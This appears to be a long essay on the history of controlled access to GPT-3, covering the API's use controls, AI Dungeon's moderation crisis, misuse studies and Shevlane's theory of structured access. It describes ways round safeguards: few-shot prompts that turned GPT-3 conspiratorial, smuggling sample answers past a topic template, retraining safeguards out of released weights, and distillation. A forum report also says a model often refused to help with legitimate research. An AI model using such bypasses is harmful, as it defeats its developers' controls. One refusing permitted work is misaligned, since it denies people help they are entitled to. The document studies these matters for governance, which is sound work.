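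Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so little between releases. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, added that a gradual rollout can expose the public to a harmful capability before the developer has dealt with it. Nolan also noted that the document never mentions staged deployment, in which a small group tests a model before a larger one gets it. However, OpenAI did say that if a model became too risky for ordinary release, it might test the model in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

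## 2020 and 2021: GPT-3 is offered only through an API

On 11 June 2020, seven months after it published the last of GPT-2's weights, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API for language models. The API's strongest model was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper but did not publish the weights, so developers could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI planned to widen access by admitting more users over time, rather than by publishing larger and larger versions as it had with GPT-2. It began with a private test that was free for two months.

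GPT-3 was also harder to control because users could often get a particular kind of text by putting a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting. With GPT-2, they usually had to fine-tune the model. For example, given three customer complaints, each with a polite reply, and then a fourth complaint, GPT-3 writes the fourth reply. The same method works equally well with examples of propaganda, and it takes no programming.

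### Why OpenAI kept the weights

In the post announcing the service, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations except big companies could run them, and an API would let smaller ones use them. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model.

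GPT-3 did need a lot of hardware. At two bytes each, its parameters fill about 350 gigabytes, and Nvidia's best data-centre chip in mid-2020 held 40, so a user needed at least nine chips just to load the model. This was a reason to offer an API, but it didn't justify withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have done both. If it had released the weights, a university or cloud company with enough chips could have run GPT-3 for others.

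The remaining two reasons, money and misuse, both favour keeping the model on the company's own servers, so that choice alone can't show which mattered more. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by saying that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The blog TechTalks pointed out that when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it had said that building a product would mean changing its focus. A sceptic could conclude that safety had become a respectable reason for not giving away something valuable, as the EFF had feared in 2019.

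OpenAI was open about the commercial motive, however, and listed it first. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted the safety argument at the launch, so OpenAI did not add it later in response to criticism. A better test is what OpenAI did when safety and business conflicted, as they soon did over the game AI Dungeon.

### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. Existing and future customers would still be able to use GPT-3 through the API. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive in its headline, but OpenAI did not in its post. The exclusive right therefore had to cover something beyond API access, which Wired later described as the underlying algorithms.

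MIT Technology Review criticized OpenAI's deal with Microsoft in the subheading of *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), which contrasted OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity with "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world."

The licence probably added little risk of misuse, because Microsoft was a single, easily identified company with a reputation to lose. But it weakens the idea that OpenAI gave the deepest access to those best able to make the technology safe. Academics who wanted to study GPT-3's faults had to apply to send it text, while Microsoft, an investor, could license the technology itself. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had suggested sharing sensitive work among organisations that met standards of security and ethics. OpenAI mentioned no such standard when it announced the licence.

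### The controls, step by step

Developers first had to request access and wait. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests. Developers who were admitted could experiment with the model, but they needed a second approval, which OpenAI called production review, before offering an application to the public. In this review, OpenAI considered whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

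Open-endedness was a key factor. If an application lets people generate as much text as they like from any prompt, an abuser can use it almost as if it were the API itself, without ever applying to OpenAI. A tool that drafts replies to customers for an employee to check is much safer. OpenAI listed several ways to constrain an application:

- have a person check the output;
- restrict who can use it and which topics it covers;
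- filter or otherwise process the text before the user sees it;
- limit the length of prompts and answers;
- monitor what people do with it.

Length limits make it slower to write thousands of harmful messages, though they don't stop anyone from writing one. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, have the same effect.

OpenAI banned some uses, including harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam. It would support other uses if the application was suitably constrained, and it decided uncertain cases individually in production review. It expected to draw finer distinctions as it gained experience. Most customers also had to use OpenAI's filters, which blocked profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

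OpenAI could monitor an application after launch, and it reserved the right to cut off access even if the developer meant no harm but had done too little to stop users from causing harm. In effect, this made developers responsible for policing their own customers, and OpenAI came to depend on how well they did it. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

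OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, allowing developers in supported countries to sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries still excluded, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI still reviewed what developers built before they could offer it to others.

OpenAI also published a clearer list of forbidden content, with nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It acknowledged that the ban on adult content was broader than it would have liked. Its system could not reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable adult content, so OpenAI prohibited both for the time being.

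OpenAI said that progress with its safeguards had made the wider access possible, citing newer models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. The announcement included no error rate for the filter and no count of the abuse OpenAI had caught. In 2022, OpenAI published more about the misuse it had seen.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a small start-up in Utah. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 with GPT-2. Within six weeks it had more than a million players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

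In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3 to its game AI Dungeon, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. The game was about as open-ended as an application can be, which made it especially easy to misuse by OpenAI's own criteria. Yet Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the filters it required most customers to use. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because OpenAI relaxed its rules for a high-risk product made by a showcase customer.

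According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system showed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Much earlier, in the game's first months, players had reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes without being asked.

Latitude later gave a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It said that it had learned of such stories among those that players published, and had itself started the discussion with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy. Latitude agreed with the change, but had to either build its own filter in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. The companies disagree about who raised the problem, but by either account OpenAI could make Latitude act quickly. Latitude believed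 that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude began testing its own filter on 26 April without telling the players. The filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player who said the filter stopped her character, a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Players also found stories that the filter should have caught but missed.

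Many players were angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff read flagged stories, including private ones, and if a flag seemed correct, they might read the player's other stories. At about the same time, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had let him download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. He searched a sample of 188,000 and found sexually explicit words in 31%. Most of this had nothing to do with children, but players had good reasons for not wanting strangers to read it. One player told Vice that the game had helped them deal with having been sexually abused as a child.

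An API with monitoring will always raise this problem to some extent. People who ran GPT-2 on their own computers could write whatever they liked without OpenAI or anyone else seeing it. Detecting abuse of an API requires examining what users write, and when the software that does this makes as many mistakes as Latitude's did, a person has to check its results.

Latitude also banned some players for text the model had written. Players found "unsafe data" in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the model for the game. Latitude removed the data and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's original model had also learned from unsafe text. Latitude is the only source for this last claim, but the claim fits the early reports that the game brought up such scenes unprompted.

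Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a compromise that OpenAI and Latitude reached in August. If a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models, which ran more slowly. Latitude's rules still applied, but a story could now continue without GPT-3 when a request triggered the filter. Latitude also stopped its manual review that month, and it later changed its main supplier of models.

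The episode shows the strength and the weakness of an API. Once OpenAI decided to act, it could change how a game with more than 20,000 daily players behaved. But it had to work through a company of 20 people who were better at building a game than at moderating one, and GPT-3 had already been in the game for about nine months.

### What outside researchers could test

OpenAI set up a separate programme to give academics access. It started with very few researchers, though tens of thousands applied, and prioritised work on fairness and representation. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were among the first to get access. They prompted five language models, at least one of them from OpenAI, with text from the web and found that all five could produce toxic language.

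Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of CTEC, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing in 2019, also got access to GPT-3. They wanted to know how much easier it would be to generate extremist text with the new model. They only had to write prompts for GPT-3, whereas GPT-2 had required a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented machine, and the fine-tuned model could write only in the style of a manifesto.

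In their clearest experiment, McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 about QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that Donald Trump would supposedly defeat. When they asked whether the person behind QAnon was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence for this. They then put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the start of the prompt and asked again. This time GPT-3 answered yes, and most of its other answers were conspiratorial too. GPT-3 could also continue a neo-Nazi forum thread as several different users and write anti-Semitic comments in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

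McGuffie and Newhouse took their printed examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which left them much less room to pick flattering results than Cornell had with its hand-picked GPT-2 stories. But they judged the texts themselves instead of showing them to readers. They looked for features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They recommended a survey as future work, as CTEC had done in 2019. The study is good evidence that GPT-3 reduced the skill and time needed to write extremist text, but not that the text would radicalise anyone.

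They also called OpenAI's preventive measures strong, but did not report testing them. OpenAI had approved their access, so they did not find out whether a propagandist with a plausible cover story could have passed its review, or how soon OpenAI would have noticed him. They were more worried about copies of GPT-3 with no safeguards.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also had free access to GPT-3 and studied its use in disinformation. Its researchers paired the model with a person who wrote the prompts and chose among the outputs. The table lists the six tasks and their outcomes from CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021.

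| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Turn a headline into a medium-length story that fits a chosen worldview | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article from a different point of view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent new conspiracy theories | Easily copied QAnon's style; effect on believers unknown |
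| Write messages aimed at particular groups, for example by race or religion | Credible messages within minutes from a person and GPT-3 together, some with racist stereotypes |
| Change people's views on a political issue | Changed some survey respondents' positions, with a person choosing the messages |

For the last task, the researchers surveyed people about American sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Reading five short messages against the sanctions doubled the share of respondents who opposed them, whereas Cornell's GPT-2 stories had not changed opinions on immigration. GPT-3 produced better writing than GPT-2, but people probably also had less settled views on sanctions than on immigration. A human editor worked with GPT-3, so the result does not show the effect of GPT-3 alone, and the change in survey answers may not last.

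Vice reported that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test their invented conspiracy theories on the public. They could therefore say that GPT-3 imitated QAnon well, but not that anyone would believe the imitation. Some journalists went further, and The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected to headlines about the model duping people.

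CSET's researchers nevertheless considered their results a low estimate, since a real propagandist would have more resources and fewer scruples. They also thought that governments such as China's and Russia's could build their own system like GPT-3, which OpenAI's controls would not affect. They advised platforms to target the fake accounts that spread such messages rather than try to determine whether software wrote the messages. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had made a similar case for using metadata.

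The API was enough for these experiments because they studied GPT-3's output. It also allowed some fine-tuning. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), Andrew Lohn of CSET said that his team had needed only half an hour of training on a small dataset to make "GPT" write like the New York Times. The team used both GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he could have meant either.

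But researchers without the weights could not study how the model worked inside or trace its knowledge of extremist groups to particular parts of the network. They also depended on OpenAI to keep the model available and unchanged. OpenAI told customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology. This was convenient for businesses, but it made experiments harder to repeat because a second team might be testing a different model. Researchers who had downloaded GPT-2 could rerun the same test on the same model years later.

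### EleutherAI's open models

In July 2020, volunteers had already formed EleutherAI to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, the kind of copy that McGuffie and Newhouse feared. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In March 2021 the group published the weights of GPT-Neo, whose largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, for anyone to download. It did the same in June with GPT-J, which had 6 billion.

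GPT-3 was about 65 times the size of the larger GPT-Neo and 29 times the size of GPT-J, but both of these EleutherAI models were larger than the full GPT-2.

Leahy defended the releases on safety grounds, arguing that researchers need to look inside large models to learn how to make them safe, and that few people outside the big companies could do so. He also thought that OpenAI had done most of the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, because it showed every well-funded group that such a model was possible and worth building.

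The first argument is strong because the API did not let researchers look inside GPT-3. The second applies only to groups that could train their own models, as did the 2019 claim that withholding GPT-2 was futile.

Soon after Latitude introduced a filter in AI Dungeon, a new company called NovelAI promised players a similar game based on GPT-Neo, with no oversight from OpenAI. A reporter for Utah Business watched the company's chat server grow to more than 6,000 members within days, before there was even a test version to play. Joining the server showed interest rather than use, but the growth suggests that many players would accept a much weaker model if nobody read their stories. OpenAI could impose rules only on people who couldn't make do with a smaller model. When it ended GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021, anyone could already download a model four times the size of the largest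 GPT-2, which OpenAI had taken nine months to release.

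## January 2022: Toby Shevlane's theory of structured access

In January 2022 Toby Shevlane, the Oxford researcher who had interviewed OpenAI's staff about GPT-2, published a paper that treated the GPT-3 API as an early example of a more general approach, which he called structured access. People who worried about the misuse of AI research were then debating "publication norms", meaning customs about what to publish, when and how. Shevlane thought the debate was too narrow because it dealt only with what information researchers should share or withhold. He wanted developers to ask how they should structure people's access to the technology.

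He also thought that this debate and the work on making AI systems safe depended on each other more than people had noticed. Much of the effort a developer puts into a model's safety is wasted if the developer then publishes the weights and somebody trains the safeguards out.

### The file and the tool

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file. When run on a suitable computer, the model can write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can give away the file, or keep it and let people use the tool, much as a keycard lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

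A developer that thinks only about information has to rely on selective disclosure, which works well for facts. A government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has and keep everything else about them secret. Know-how is harder to divide up, because the same knowledge serves many purposes. Shevlane argued that no amount of it lets a person do only good things, since anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

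Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often "unethical, biased or offensive", so they published the model without the last piece of code, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Users get no replies until they find a substitute for that code online, and then they get all of them, including the offensive ones. Shevlane allowed that people who bother to find the code might be more responsible on average, but he considered this a very imprecise and insecure way to control how people use a model.

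Shevlane's claim about know-how is a little too strong, since some disclosures help one side more than the other. The two million GPT-2 samples OpenAI published were useful for training detectors but of little use to a spammer. But the claim holds for the weights, which were what most people wanted.

Selective disclosure is also irreversible. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post summarising the paper, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can wait for the effects to appear and then withdraw a feature. He also pointed out that laboratories had not shared many of the most capable recent models at all, so structured access would give outsiders more than they had.

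### Use controls and how people escape them

Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The interaction must prevent the user from using the system harmfully, intentionally or not, and from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system.

Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when and how. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would probably also leave the model without general medical knowledge. It could instead vet its users and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. Google combined both kinds of control in a face-recognition service that recognised only a set list of celebrities and was open only to approved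 customers.

Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, which would otherwise restrict only people who choose to follow them. If a developer builds a model with many safeguards but then publishes the weights, code and training data, a user can retrain the model until it learns whatever the developer left out. The user can also repeat the original training with one change, such as editing the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Vetting fails too, because anyone with the file can give it to people the developer would have refused.

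Shevlane compared this with laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen orders in case a customer wants to make a bioweapon. A customer who owns a printing machine doesn't need to order from a laboratory, so as the machines spread, some biologists have called for manufacturers to build locks into the hardware.

### A copy on the user's computer, or none

A developer can try to apply both kinds of control to a model that runs on the user's own hardware, or it can keep the model and let users access it over the internet. The table shows how Shevlane compares the two approaches.

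| | The user has a copy | The developer keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in software | Safeguards built into the model and filters supplied with it | The same, and the developer can update them |
| Use controls in procedure | Choosing who gets a copy; licence keys that expire | Logins, different rules for different users, limits on the number of requests, monitoring |
| Modification and reproduction controls | Disguising or encrypting the weights | The user never has the weights; the developer can vet any fine-tuning |
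| Changing the rules later | Difficult | Easy |

Researchers had suggested several ways to protect a model that is already on somebody else's computer. A developer can train a smaller, simpler model on the original's output and distribute only the new model, which is harder to fine-tune and doesn't reveal the original's structure. It can add weights that have no effect unless somebody changes them, in which case the model stops working properly. It can also train the model to perform well only for users who have a secret key. Shevlane did not report how well these methods hold up against a determined attacker, and he called protecting a model in this way "an uphill struggle". He thought it worth attempting mainly where the internet connection is unreliable, as in a self-driving car.

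The opposite extreme is to share only a model's results. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures of proteins in the virus that causes COVID-19, then gave biologists the predictions but no way to use the model.

Shevlane used a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics to show how the controls work together. The application places each user's question at the end of a template containing three sample questions with answers. Two are about mathematics and have normal answers. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 American presidential election, and the sample answer is an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so even without retraining it should answer a question about triangles and decline one about politics.

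The template is a software control on use. A procedural control backs it up, because OpenAI was wary of open-ended chatbots and more willing to accept one with a narrow subject. If the application's developer later removed the template to sell a general chatbot, OpenAI could in theory notice the change in the prompts sent to its servers.

Shevlane described the template as a hope, and there was reason to doubt it would work. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown in 2020 that three sample answers could make GPT-3 respond like a conspiracy theorist. The user's question goes into the same prompt as the template, so a user can include his own sample answers in a long enough "question". The template keeps honest users on the subject, but the developer still has to monitor what people type to catch the others. AI Dungeon's players had experienced in 2021 how intrusive such monitoring can be. Shevlane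 thought developers could monitor people in ways that protect their privacy, but he listed this among the problems still to solve.

### Why GPT-2 does not count

Shevlane classed GPT-2's staged release as selective disclosure. Releasing the smaller versions first was a very imprecise way to discourage a particular use, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless uses. OpenAI also had no control over how people modified the model, since anyone who downloaded a version could fine-tune it, as the Middlebury researchers did with extremist writing.

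Part of the 2019 experiment does fit his definition, because some of OpenAI's partner researchers used the withheld versions of GPT-2 through an interface, under an agreement, without receiving the weights. OpenAI had therefore tried structured access on a small scale before it built a business on the same idea.

### Where the idea came from

The name "structured access" echoes "structured transparency", a term that the technologist Eric Drexler suggested to Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, who used it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They wanted to let people use sensitive information without exposing all of it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a sniffer dog can tell the police whether a bag contains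 explosives without revealing what else is inside.

Trask and colleagues described three obstacles:

- The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually do what they like with it.
- The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal more than they want to. A driving licence proves that a customer is old enough to drink, but also shows the barman the customer's other details.
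- The recursive oversight problem arises when people appoint a trusted inspector to deal with the other two. The inspector sees everything, and somebody then has to watch the inspector.

Trask and colleagues hoped that new methods from cryptography would ease the last two. A hospital could, for example, run a researcher's calculation on its patient records and send back only the answer. They thought nobody could fully solve the copy problem. Shevlane's proposal avoids some of it because the developer never hands over the model file. He said that structured transparency governs what people know about an AI system, while structured access also governs what they can do with it. The distinction is not very sharp, because Trask and colleagues had also included in structured transparency what people may do with what they learn.

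Shevlane's other starting point was *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In it, he and Dafoe noted that both sides of the argument over GPT-2 had borrowed ideas from computer security. Richard Socher of Salesforce, one of the critics, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as they do in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, which made OpenAI's delay of several months look excessive.

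Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. The maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a 2003 case in which locksmiths accused a computer-security researcher of irresponsibility for showing how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to any one of its doors. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building.

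Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the misuse of AI often resembles the locks example, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Software might detect an artificial voice, but someone would have to run it on private calls and tolerate false alarms.

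Publication helps most the attackers who could use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory releases. A new scientific insight helps skilled groups that would not have thought of it, while published weights help people who could run a model but can't afford to train one. For GPT-2, these were hobbyists and small-time spammers.

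They argued tentatively that publication would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They based this on reasoning and examples, and deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm. Their argument also relies on a rule that is open to dispute, that researchers should ignore the chance that somebody else will soon publish the same result and ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. This makes sense as a rule for everyone, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. But a single laboratory that follows it may lose the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm. OpenAI was in roughly that position in the autumn of 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 although anyone could download the Brown students' copy.

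Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. This offers an alternative when publishing the model would help attackers too much and withholding it would deprive everyone else.

### Who decides

The obvious objection to structured access is that the developer decides who may use a powerful technology and for what. The developer may have a commercial interest in those decisions and may not have to justify them to anyone. Shevlane raised this objection himself and gave two replies.

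Shevlane argued that downloading a model does not give people the kind of power that matters, because they can do what they like with their own copies but have no say over what others do with theirs. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how everyone may use it, and open release can achieve the first while undermining the second. For example, several American cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, and such bans are harder to enforce when anyone can download the software.

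His other reply was that free access to a tool often helps those who already have power. If everybody could get handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests. An employee who gets software for monitoring workers can't use it on his boss. A developer that controls access could even refuse to serve a government that wants AI for political repression.

The distinction between freedom and a say over the rules is a good one, but it does not justify structured access as it existed in 2022. GPT-3's users had no say over OpenAI's rules, as AI Dungeon's players had found, and they also lacked the freedom that comes with a download. That freedom is valuable partly because a person with his own copy doesn't depend on a company's prices, politics or survival, which Shevlane's reply doesn't address. The comparison to handcuffs also suits surveillance software, which is useful mostly to people with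 authority over others, better than it suits a program that writes. A charity with two employees may gain more from a writing program than a ministry with a press office would.

Shevlane accepted that the developer's power would be shared only if others helped make the rules. Governments could forbid developers to supply certain capabilities, as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or independent bodies could set the standards. This is sensible, but it brings back the recursive oversight problem, because a government that decides who may use AI systems could also abuse its power. Trask and colleagues had warned that their tools could be used to enforce bad rules as well as good ones, and that people should always ask for whom an arrangement is ideal.

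### The shared hub

Shevlane's most concrete proposal for sharing decisions about access was a central platform, which he described as "GitHub for structured access". It would host models from many developers behind one interface, and its own experts would decide who could use which capabilities. University laboratories, which often can't afford to build an API, could use it to share their models without publishing the weights.

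Later in 2022, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane suggested in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the American government should build a system for structured access. Congress had ordered plans for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing power and data. The paper proposed that the NAIRR also offer models, some on its own servers and others on the servers of the companies that made them. Researchers would get access to most models easily and apply separately for those with a high potential for misuse.

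The proposal was cheap by the standards of the field. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing, while training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Giving each of roughly 19,000 American doctoral students in AI enough for five such studies would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model of the time. Persuading companies to take part was harder. Anderljung and colleagues could offer them payment, good security and a better reputation, but could not compel a company that preferred to decide for itself.

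Companies have mostly continued to decide who gets access. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that universities or the US National AI Research Resource should vet researchers, so that companies could not favour the ones they liked, but acknowledged that some companies might refuse. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together about 40 specialists to discuss outside access. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that arrangements were still fragmented and depended largely on private companies.

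### Can outsiders study a model through an API?

Shevlane expected structured access to be good for research. By 2022 academics had already used the GPT-3 API to measure how truthful and biased the model was, and OpenAI had begun to let users fine-tune it. He wanted developers to go further. They could give researchers special logins and provide copies of a model from earlier stages of its training, so that researchers could see when it learned something. For interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, an outsider could send the developer a program to run on the model, and the developer would return the results.

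For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they need. They sorted access into five kinds: getting text from the model, fine-tuning it, looking at its internals, changing its internals, and knowing background facts such as what it was trained on. Most tests of what models can do needed only the text, though it was preferable to fine-tune the model first. Interpretability research often needed to look at the internals and change them.

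An ordinary API was therefore enough for the most common kind of safety test. But researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had given up some projects, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get suitable access. This effect is easy to overlook because abandoned studies aren't published. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" for trusted users, with fine-tuning, more information about each model, sets of related models to compare, and the scores that the model gives to each possible next word. They also asked for old versions to remain available, which GPT-3's users could not count on.

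The strongest criticism of ordinary APIs came from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguished these kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What an outside tester gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends in text and reads the answers |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each word |
| White-box | Has the whole model and can examine, alter and fine-tune it |
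| Outside-the-box | Gets documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results |

A black-box tester has to guess what to ask, and a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so unusual failures are easy to miss. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to defeat a safeguard. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the model does not normally show.

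*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reaches a different conclusion. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and considers AI systems well suited to it, because a tester can easily question them repeatedly and see how they would really behave. The two positions are compatible. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has found a problem without needing to see the weights. Deeper access helps most when the tester fails, because it is then hard to tell whether the model is safe or the questions were poor.

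Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like but can't copy the parameters. This is very close to what Shevlane had suggested for interpretability. Their criticism therefore applies to the shallow APIs that companies offered and supports the deeper version of structured access that he hoped for.

Some obstacles to research were unrelated to the depth of access, and developers could remove them without revealing anything about a model's internals. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that developers might suspend the accounts of people testing a model for harmful behaviour, because the tests broke the terms of service, and that few offered a proper appeal. Most also did not make clear which version of a model a researcher was using.

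Four years after Shevlane's paper, access had improved less than he had hoped. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators were often still limited to black-box access and given days when they needed weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators could now read the model's written reasoning, which helps show whether it can't do a task or is refusing to. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access that could define it, from black-box access with little information for a minor update to white-box access with full information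 for a model much more capable than the last.

Interpretability access has mostly remained a proposal. When the user apc shared Shevlane's summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, one reader asked whether he could buy a subscription to Anthropic's interpretability tools. He also pointed out that good tools are hard to build and even harder to prepare for outsiders. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Charnock and colleagues thought methods for examining a model without exposing it still had to become more efficient before developers could rely on them for very large models.

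By the summer of 2026, outsiders had a more basic complaint, that employees of the leading companies could use better models than anyone else. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from around the end of June, argued that this was causing safety researchers outside those companies to fall behind. Its author did not expect safeguards to add much to the problem, but some of the researchers who replied disagreed. One said that Anthropic's Fable model often refused to help with strategy research that involved little more than reviewing documents. Another quoted a public statement by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that OpenAI had given it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for a test before release. These are individual reports, but they show a general difficulty with use controls. A filter can't easily distinguish people who study misuse from those who intend it, so researchers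 need exemptions, and the company decides whether to grant them.

This dependence can also affect what evaluators say. In the replies, one participant thought METR had good reason not to reveal any special access, because other groups would then pester the companies for the same access and make the companies less willing to help. Others objected that evaluators should not have to keep quiet about whether they have the access they need.

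### Copying without the file

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) concluded that API access "solves the copy and bundling problems". This is true of the model file, but it overstates how well API access protects the model's abilities, which outsiders can still imitate through distillation. The imitation is usually incomplete because it is trained only on collected answers. But the imitator owns the resulting model, and the original developer's controls do not apply to it.

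Shevlane knew of this risk and suggested limiting how many requests each user can make. The limit is difficult to set because a large business may legitimately send more requests than an imitator needs, and a researcher who wants reliable measurements has to repeat the same requests many times.

Deeper access for researchers makes the problem worse. Seeing the probabilities a model gives to each word lets evaluators measure more precisely, but Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design. They thought leaks by evaluators were unlikely, but suggested contracts, temporary accounts and activity logs. These precautions are reasonable for a dozen known organisations but would be much harder to apply to every API customer, which is a good argument for the special logins Shevlane proposed.

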